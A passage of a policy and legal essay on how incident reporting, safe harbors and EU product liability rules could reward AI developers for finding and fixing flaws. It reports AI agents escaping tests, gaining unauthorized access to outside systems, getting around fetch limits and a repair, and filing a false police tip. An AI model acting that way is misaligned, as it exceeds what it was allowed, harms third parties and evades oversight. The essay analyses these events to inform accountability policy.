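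Aviation has much more experience with incident reporting than AI does. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Within two years the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of them. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

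More than two million reports have come in since 1976. Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

NASA's reporting system mainly protects individuals from the FAA. It doesn't stop passengers from suing an airline, and their lawyers can search the published reports for other crews who had the same problem. Many airlines also run their own reporting programs, and judges have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can see those reports. A federal court in Florida gave pilots' reports limited protection after an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect such reports after a 2006 crash in Lexington. Pilots who report mistakes fear losing their licenses, while AI developers fear losing a lawsuit, so a similar system for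 AI would probably help a developer's engineers more than the developer itself.

Medicine is a closer comparison because the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects institutions. A hospital can analyze an error and send the analysis to a patient safety organization, an outside group that studies errors from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions. Patients who sue can still get their medical records and other original records, and question the staff.

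The privilege doesn't always protect records when states impose reporting duties of their own. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see hospitals' records of their errors. In 2017, the state's supreme court held that records a hospital must keep under state law don't become privileged just because the hospital also places them in its federal patient safety system. A similar law for AI could fail in the same way. If California requires a report of an incident, a developer may not be able to shield that report by sending a copy to a confidential industry group.

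In 2019 federal inspectors reported that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that most of these hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent errors. This finding reflects the hospitals' opinions, not a count of injuries. An earlier federal review looked at patients treated in October 2008, before the patient safety organization system was fully running. It found that staff had reported only about 14 percent of the harm to their own hospital's reporting system, mostly because they hadn't thought the events needed reporting. Legal protection does nothing to get people to report events they don't think need reporting. This problem is probably common at AI companies too, because an odd reply from a chatbot may look like one of thousands.

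Making a developer's explanation of an incident privileged would also hurt plaintiffs more in AI than in medicine. A patient's lawyer can show the medical record to another surgeon, who will often see what went wrong. The lawyer for an injured chatbot user might get every log and still not know why the model answered as it did, because the people best able to work that out work for the defendant. A law that made their analysis privileged would have to give plaintiffs another way to learn what they found, such as the right to have an expert test the old model.

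### How one disclosure led to others

Since few AI incidents meet the American definitions, most of what the public knows about them comes from companies that chose to publish it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give one reason to publish: a developer's account of a failure can show others how to improve their own safeguards. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026.

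After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test, Anthropic checked its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and published them on July 30. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic noticed that the first search had missed a batch, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

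A developer that feared liability above all would not have run the second search, and arguably not the first. Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the previous section's argument that fear should discourage searching more than fixing. But these cases gave few people a reason to sue, since nobody appears to have been physically hurt, unlike in the chatbot suits.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the company's corrections. Anthropic paused some of its tests and training and moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests into more secure environments. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked the outside organizations that test its models with reduced safeguards to adopt similar precautions, because the first three incidents had happened in a partner's misconfigured environment. Anthropic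 called the incidents "a failure of operational security" and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

Other developers could use this advice at once, even if they had never disclosed anything. Kolt and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement in which developers would learn about one another's risks, harms and safeguards only if they contributed information too. This would stop companies from benefiting without taking part, and it might make lawyers more comfortable because fewer people would read each report. But developers that contribute nothing would miss the warnings, and they may be the ones that need them most. NASA's system shares its lessons with every airline, including those whose pilots never submit reports.

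### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

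On July 18, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about the case. It filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have seen somebody matching the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it not to fill in forms.

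Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic said it was changing its training. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also turned off live web access in all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that access was to stay off until Anthropic had confirmed that its monitoring could catch such behavior.

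Anthropic is probably right that these cases had little effect on the outside world. But a spam filter on someone else's website stopped the false tip. Without it, a detective might have spent days on the tip or questioned an innocent person. Kolt and colleagues recommend that developers report near misses like this, which incident databases tend to leave out. SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't have required Anthropic to report it, and neither will the RAISE Act. The police's complaint about the delay is also reasonable. A company that waits to publish its incidents together can still write to each affected organization as soon as it learns of an incident.

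### The planned European investigations

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Later that month, Constantin (2026) described this as an inquiry by the EU's AI Office in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* and noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these events. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open within weeks. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. The investigations would concern the summer breaches, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

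The worry that honesty has been punished is more justified for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. But Anthropic found its incidents by searching records that nobody outside the company could see. If it is fined for what it found, another developer's lawyer could reasonably advise against searching.

A simple comparison shows how large the problem is. Suppose a developer has found an incident that no outsider has noticed. Disclosing it would cost P in fines and claims. If the developer stays silent, there is a probability q that somebody else exposes the incident, in which case the cost is H. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

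P < qH.

If a developer has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding an incident, disclosure makes financial sense only if being caught would cost more than ten times as much as disclosing. At 50 percent, it would have to cost more than twice as much. The Philadelphia police would probably never have identified the source of their false tip, so the chance of exposure was close to zero, but Anthropic still disclosed the incident. Perhaps it expected disclosure to cost very little. It may also have cared about its reputation for openness or thought disclosure was right, and the formula includes neither motive.

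The Commission can influence all three quantities. It would raise H relative to P if it fined companies for weak precautions in their tests and fined them more heavily when they had hidden the same weakness. It could also raise q by sending developers that have disclosed nothing the same questions it sent OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether they have searched their own test records. At the moment, the Commission has little to ask about when a company hasn't searched its records.

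The legal outcome is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this. If the experts are right, the companies may pay nothing, but neither could have been sure of that when it published.

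So far, disclosure seems to have helped safety more than it has hurt it. It led a second company to find four break-ins and change how it tests its models. The investigations are too recent to have changed what companies publish. If they make companies less open, the first sign would probably be incident reports with less detail about causes, since a company can leave that out without breaking any promise to disclose incidents.

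### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in its offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

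In November, OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay matters more after an incident than in a routine review, because other developers may have the same flaw.

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made it clearer how much these rights to redact matter. The report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about an incident. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing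 material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they usually can't tell from a company's own report.

Similar redactions would do more damage in an incident report. A description of how a model escaped its controls may well contain training details that a competitor could use, so the company would have a legitimate reason to remove the explanation that outsiders most need. A good agreement would list facts that the company can never remove, such as when it discovered the flaw, who was harmed, when it made the fix, and whether the fix worked when the evaluator tested it. None of these would help a competitor train a better model.

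Evaluators also make it more likely that a hidden incident becomes known, which gives companies less reason to hide it. Anthropic's fourth incident suggests that evaluators can have this effect before they read anything, because a company that has to assemble its records for an outsider looks at them again.

Outside evaluators add to a developer's legal exposure. An evaluator is not the company's lawyer, so its notes are unlikely to be privileged, and a plaintiff can subpoena them. The company's right to remove material from a published report doesn't allow it to withhold that material from a court. The company can ask the judge for a protective order limiting who may see the documents, but the plaintiff's lawyers will normally still have access. Whatever evaluators learn about a flaw, including how long the developer took to fix it, may therefore become evidence.

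## Writing a safe harbor that rewards correction

A developer creates evidence every time it reports an incident, lets evaluators in or fixes a flaw. In return, legislators can offer a safe harbor, which reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions. American legislators have written several for AI since 2024, and some would protect a developer even if it never fixed a flaw.

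### What the drafter has to decide

The drafter of a safe harbor has to choose what a developer must do to earn protection. The developer could be required to find a flaw itself, report it, fix it before a deadline, or meet a general standard such as a published risk management framework. A careful company does all of these, but they aren't interchangeable, because a company can meet the general standard and still ignore a flaw it finds months later.

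The protection can range from a lower fine to complete immunity. The options in between are a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which a plaintiff can try to disprove, and a rule that keeps evidence of the fix from jurors. The presumption helps against negligence claims but does little against strict liability.

A safe harbor can waive the state's own fines without taking anything from injured people, but if it blocks injury suits, it rewards the developer at the expense of victims. A company also needs to be able to lose the protection, for example by hiding what it knew or missing a deadline. Otherwise it could break the same rule every month and stay protected by correcting itself each time.

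### One flaw under two designs

Suppose an engineer discovers in March that a chatbot's self-harm filter stops working after 50 messages. The flaw has already injured 40 people. Left unfixed, it will injure another 12 before the developer retires the model in December. A prompt fix would prevent 10 of those injuries. The fix costs $1 million, the average award is $1 million, and each victim has a 40 percent chance of winning in court.

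Preventing ten injuries saves the developer $4 million. But if news of the flaw and the fix raises each earlier victim's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the developer can expect to pay those victims $4 million more. The fix itself costs another $1 million. Counting only liability and the cost of the fix, the developer is $1 million better off if it does nothing.

Under a correction design, the developer qualifies for protection if it finds the flaw before anyone else reports it, tells the state within 15 days and fixes the flaw within 60. People already injured then can't use the developer's report or the fix to prove fault or defect, even under strict liability, and the state waives its fines. Injured people can still sue and use all other evidence, including the old test results. The developer loses the protection if it misses a deadline or is found to have known about the flaw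 earlier. Fixing the flaw now costs $1 million and saves $4 million.

The 40 earlier victims give up $4 million that they would have expected to receive if the developer had come forward without protection. But without protection this developer would have kept quiet, so the victims probably would never have had the evidence.

Under a paperwork design, the developer publishes a safety plan and a summary of its tests when it releases the model. In return, nobody can sue it over an injury unless it was reckless. This developer published both documents, so all 52 victims get nothing, even though they could have expected about $21 million in total at the same odds. The fix still costs $1 million, but it no longer saves the developer anything in claims.

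The exception for recklessness helps a little, since a developer that ignored its engineer's finding might well count as reckless. But the developer can easily avoid that risk by never testing conversations longer than fifty messages. Under the correction design, it would want to run the test, because it is protected only if it finds the flaw first.

### Texas and the missing cure

The Texas Legislature's AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and can sue a company only after giving it 60 days' notice. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent another violation, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it doesn't.

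The 60-day cure period rewards correction only after the state has noticed the problem. A company that expects to cure a violation in time risks no fine by waiting for the state's notice. Companies that knowingly broke the law, or had broken the same rule before, get the same 60 days.

A separate defense is supposed to encourage companies to look for violations themselves. A court may not hold a company liable if the company "discovers a violation" through testing, feedback, state guidelines or an internal review. The clause doesn't require the company to do anything about the violation. Lawyers also disagree about whether the company must comply with a recognized risk framework. A summary on Mondaq seems to treat substantial compliance as an additional requirement, while the law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats compliance as another way to qualify. The statute attaches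 the phrase about compliance only to internal review.

If the clause is read literally, a developer could discover a violation in a test, leave it unfixed and still have a defense. A judge might reject that reading, since it would make the 60-day cure period pointless for any company that tests its products. But a drafter could have prevented the argument by adding two words.

The clause will rarely matter for the flaws behind the chatbot suits. Texas forbids building a system that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, and a system whose filter fails after fifty messages doesn't fit that description. A test also seems unlikely to show a company what it had intended. The defense applies only to the attorney general's suits, so it doesn't block a family's negligence suit.

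### Colorado's two attempts

An earlier act of the Colorado General Assembly (2024) included the two missing words, giving a defense to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. The company had to prove that it had found the violation through testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The defense set no deadline and applied only to actions by the attorney general, but it came closer to rewarding correction than anything now in force in Texas.

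The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The governor signed a repeal on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new statute covers automated decisions about people in areas such as education and employment. It replaces the old defenses with a 60-day cure period, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Member Comparison Final CAIA Revisions* (2026).

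Colorado's new act improves on Texas's law in one respect. The attorney general doesn't have to offer a cure period to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. But a company that finds and fixes its own violation no longer earns a defense by doing so, and the main benefit of the fix is that the attorney general may never notice the violation.

The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Its cure clause expires in 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many companies got a cure period and how many failed to use it. Those figures would at least show whether a deadline gets companies to fix violations, though not how many violations they fixed before anyone complained.

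### Protection in exchange for documents

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is an almost pure example of the paperwork design. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or an act that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill would not cover a teenager's suicide, so the *Raine* suit could go ahead.

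The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model." The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor for harm after release and respond to it, but the immunity didn't depend on doing either. If, a month after release, a developer discovered a way to misuse its model, it could leave the flaw unfixed and keep its immunity unless a court called that reckless. A developer could also skip the documents if it didn't foresee that a new model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. That exception could cover most releases from a company that makes small updates.

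Cutinello, reporting on a committee hearing for The Daily Line, called SB 3444 an initiative of OpenAI. In April 2026, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quoted a Wired report that the company was backing it. Law professor Gabriel Weil objected in Fortune (2026) that the bill would give developers nearly total protection for meeting weak requirements. By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Miller quoted its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer telling the state senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444."

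The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. In July the governor signed a different law, which requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law was modeled on the California and New York laws.

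The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, also relies on documents but requires more. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. The developer would get immunity from civil suits over the AI's errors if it published a description of the model and its instructions, and told professionals about known limitations. It would have 30 days to update those documents after discovering a significant new way the model fails.

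The bill would make the developer tell people about a flaw, which is valuable because a doctor who knows that a model confuses two drugs can check for that mistake. But the developer could disclose the flaw without fixing it. Some victims would still have a claim, since a patient could sue the doctor, but the doctor may know much less about the model than the developer does. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill.

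### Protection in exchange for certification

A legislature could instead ask private experts to judge whether a developer is careful enough. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. In one version, a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. A senate committee stopped the bill from advancing in May 2025, and it does not appear to have become law.

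Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a stronger version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, and developers could choose one and submit to its standards and yearly audits. A certified developer could not be sued for injuries caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would remain liable for its own use of them, for instance if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people. It would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

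Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology like the telephone or electricity. Nobody can sue a phone company because a criminal used its lines for fraud, and intelligence can be misused in even more ways. Ball also thinks that randomly chosen juries would set poor technical standards, and that plaintiffs would pursue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one. These points are reasonable when a stranger uses AI to commit a crime, but they apply less well when a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, because the developer trained the model to hold that conversation.

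A court would therefore have to decide what counts as misuse. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's death partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Ball's proposal covers harm from misuse by others, so it probably wouldn't apply when a user harms himself, but that exclusion should be explicit in the statute.

Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a careless certifier's license, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. This gives companies a reason to avoid weak certifiers, but it may also give them a reason to hide failures, because a report of a serious one could end protection for both the developer and its competitors.

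Ball also offers softer versions, in which the immunity stops at a certain number of deaths or $500 million in property damage, or a presumption of reasonable care replaces it. None of these makes protection depend on fixing a flaw by a deadline, although a certifier could add that requirement to its own standards.

Annual audits are also too infrequent for a product that changes every few weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that those conclusions lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true, and that serious incidents trigger new reviews. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the US regulator of accounting firms.

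Auditors with this kind of access would let a legislature reward developers that discover, disclose and correct flaws, without relying on the developers' word. They could check when an employee first noticed a flaw and test whether the correction works. Testing is necessary because a developer can honestly believe it has fixed a flaw when it hasn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around a repair within days, and OpenAI might have certified that repair under a cure clause like the one in Texas.

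| Text | What earns protection | Must the developer fix the flaw? | Whose claims it limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, cure period | Curing within 60 days of notice | Yes | The state's | In force |
| Texas, self-discovery | Finding a violation through testing, feedback or review | Not in the wording | The state's | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Finding and curing, and following a framework | Yes | The state's | Repealed before taking effect |
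| Colorado, 2026 act | Curing within 60 days of notice | Yes | The state's | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing a protocol and a report | No | Everyone's, for critical harms | Stalled in committee |
| RISE Act | Publishing and updating documents | No | Professionals' clients' | Apparently not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Private certification | Only if the certifier requires it | Injured people's | Apparently not enacted |

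### Polluters who report themselves

No AI safe harbor has been in force long enough to measure its effect. The closest tested example is the audit policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which dates from 1995. Under the 2000 revision, a company that finds its own violation must disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must also take steps to prevent another, and must come forward before a regulator or plaintiff would have found the violation.

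A company that meets every condition avoids the punitive part of the fine. One that meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or similar system still gets 75 percent off that part. Either way, the EPA can collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so that it doesn't profit from delay. An AI law could similarly make a developer give up what it earned from a feature after learning that the feature was dangerous.

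The 21 days begin when any employee has good reason to believe there may be a violation. An AI law needs a similar definition of discovery, or a developer could say it didn't "discover" a flaw until its executives accepted the engineers' findings. The EPA policy's exclusion of violations that caused serious actual harm would be harder to copy. In AI, it would rule out a chatbot flaw that had already killed someone, and a developer has most reason to fear a jury after a death.

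*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Companies that volunteer may already have been planning to improve, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

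*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) had less encouraging results when it compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was fairly minor, and more likely to involve a failure to file reports than actual pollution. This makes sense if a lower fine is the only reward, since a company with a late form has little else to fear, while one that has polluted a river also expects lawsuits. A similar policy for AI would probably attract many reports of missing documents but few of dangerous models. The enforcement finding suggests that it would attract even fewer if regulators never inspected anyone.

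### Doctors who say sorry

State apology laws test the other kind of reward, which is keeping evidence from a jury. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with eight years of claims data from a national insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment to resolve a claim. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference. The researchers attribute the increase to apologies that alert patients to errors. Those patients can't quote the apology in court, but they can sue and look for other evidence.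 Patients may be more likely to notice a surgical error without being told.

An earlier study, Ho and Liu's *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), was more favorable to apology laws. It found that they could speed up settlements, and that payments fell most in cases with severe injuries. The 2019 study used data directly from an insurer, including claims that public records miss, so it is better evidence on how often patients sue, though it covers only one specialty.

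Many people harmed by a chatbot are probably like the nonsurgical patients, because they may not know that a flaw contributed to their harm. This weakens the correction design. Suppose that only 30 of the 40 earlier victims would have sued, and that the developer's announcement prompts the other ten to sue. At $400,000 each, their claims add $4 million to the $1 million cost of the fix, and the developer again loses $1 million by coming forward.

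A legislature could address this with a fine for concealment that adds more than $1 million to the developer's expected cost of keeping quiet. The fine would also require someone with the power to inspect the developer's records. The legislature shouldn't solve the problem by letting the developer hide the flaw from the people it hurt.

### Who pays the injured

Critics of immunity usually object that it removes the pressure to fix flaws and leaves victims unpaid. Defenders of private certification reply that audits would supply the pressure. Audits might do so if auditors tested for the right flaws and could act within days. But an injured person has a reason to complain about a flaw that no auditor thought to look for, and immunity makes that complaint much less effective.

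Ball points out that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of what defendants pay out in injury suits, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. That program is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund, but not for granting immunity alone, which would leave victims with nothing. None of the seven terms in Ball's outline creates a fund.

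Hospitals have also tried admitting errors without any immunity. From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system disclosed its errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the program. But the result suggests that a company can disclose its errors and compensate people without being ruined by lawsuits.

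A legislature that wants to encourage corrections could therefore waive fines and limit punitive damages for a developer that finds, reports and fixes a flaw on time, while keeping victims' right to compensation for their injuries. This is a smaller reward than immunity, and the EPA's experience suggests that some developers with serious flaws would turn it down, though they would still be liable for the harm.

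### People who find other companies' flaws

Other safe harbors protect outsiders who test AI systems. A researcher who finds that a filter fails after fifty messages may have broken the developer's terms of use by sending messages about suicide. The developer could close the account or threaten to sue. The texts above would not protect the researcher, because they cover companies' liability for their own systems.

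*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers and give them some protection against losing their accounts. The promise alone is of limited use to a researcher who can no longer log in. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but private companies can still sue under that law, and it isn't clear that asking a chatbot about suicide counts as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI's trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans, didn't come from that law.

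Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for both good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap," where nobody is responsible for harm. A sensible law would protect a researcher who tests the filter and reports the results to the developer, but not one who copies other users' conversations. It would leave the developer's liability unchanged.

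Protected researchers, like the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, make it harder for a developer to hide a flaw. Protecting them takes nothing away from injured people, so this safe harbor is the easiest of these to defend. In computer security, Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. That would be far too long for a chatbot flaw that is already hurting people. A researcher who found one might reasonably give the developer a few days, and could warn parents about the danger without explaining how to reproduce the flaw.

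## Changing product liability law so that repair pays

A legislature can lower liability for developers that correct flaws, through a safe harbor, or raise it for developers that don't. The European Union is about to try the second approach with product liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026. American senators and law professors have proposed their own changes.

A change to product liability law can make it more expensive to leave a flaw in place, which encourages fixes. It can also make it more expensive to admit a flaw, which discourages companies from looking for flaws and explaining them. Finally, it can change how much a later fix counts as evidence that the old version was defective.

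### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive. Each member state must pass a law to carry it out. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm.

The European Union's new product liability directive originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026," while the old directive continued to cover those released before that date, so neither covered products released on December 9. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the new directive's date to December 8.

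Article 4(1) lists software as a product. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and the developer counts as the manufacturer. A developer therefore can't escape strict liability in Europe by arguing, as it might in California, that its chatbot is a service. The preamble does exclude "information", such as the content of e-books, and a developer could argue that its chatbot's answers fall under that exclusion. That argument seems weak when the complaint is that a safeguard failed.

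Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes the foreseeable behavior of children. OpenAI's "misuse" defense in *Raine* would be harder to make under this test. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users not to rely on a chatbot in a crisis would not be enough.

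### What a judge may conclude from a fix

Judges decide almost all civil cases in Europe without a jury, and the directive has no repair rule to stop them from hearing about a later fix. But Article 7(3) bars a court from finding a product defective "for the sole reason" that a better version, including an update, came out later.

A judge can still consider the fix alongside other evidence. If a developer's tests showed in March that a filter failed, and the developer replaced it in April, the replacement may help persuade the judge that the test results were serious. The preamble justifies Article 7(3) as a way to protect consumer choice and encourage innovation, whereas Rule 407 was written mainly to avoid discouraging repairs.

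Recalls get different treatment because Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to take into account any recall or other safety intervention, whether by an authority or the company itself. The preamble's only limit is that an intervention should not create a presumption of defect. A European judge therefore has to weigh a recall that an American judge might keep from the jury.

One change to a chatbot could fall under both provisions. If a developer retrains its model after a death, the new version is an update and arguably also a safety intervention. The developer's lawyers would prefer the judge to see it as an ordinary update. That gives the developer some reason to describe a safety fix as a general improvement, and users and other developers would then learn much less about the danger.

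### Liability for a missing update

Manufacturers in Europe can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from software, or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety," and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

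Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January, and in June teenagers discover that its self-harm filter fails when they ask it to write a play. If someone is injured in August, the developer can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the trick in January. The directive doesn't specify how many days a developer has to respond. The preamble discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, so a developer might argue that the provision covers only security flaws, but the article itself refers to safety in general.

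The preamble also states that the directive doesn't require updates. A developer that doesn't fix a flaw therefore doesn't violate the directive, but it has to compensate the people the flaw injures. Rule 407 doesn't require a fix either, since it governs only what a jury hears.

Supplying an update can reduce a manufacturer's liability even if some people never install it. The manufacturer isn't liable for the lack of an update that the product's owner chose not to install, and under Article 13 a court may reduce compensation for an injured person who carelessly ignored one. This gives a company that sells a downloadable model a reason to publish a fix even though it can't replace every copy. Free, open-source models that nobody supplies commercially are exempt from the directive.

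Models already on the market before December 9 stay under the 1985 rules. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. If adding a filter brought a model under the new rules, developers would have a reason not to change their older models.

The text suggests that most safety fixes are not substantial changes. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, Article 4(18) treats a change as substantial only if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A filter that only reduces risk fails the second condition. A filter that abruptly ends conversations with suicidal people might meet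 it, so a developer's first risk assessment should describe the updates it expects to make.

### Evidence and presumptions

American discovery is unusually broad, and companies in much of Europe have had to hand over far less evidence. Article 9 narrows the difference. Once an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to disclose it, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

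This makes damaging records riskier to have. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states don't treat messages to a company's in-house lawyers as privileged. But refusing to write a report would protect a company less than it does in the United States, because the directive's preamble says courts can order a company to create new documents by compiling evidence it already has. For example, a judge could have a developer tabulate all the conversations in which its filter failed.

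A developer can't disclose the results of a test it never ran, so it might still prefer not to test. Two provisions reduce the benefit of not knowing:

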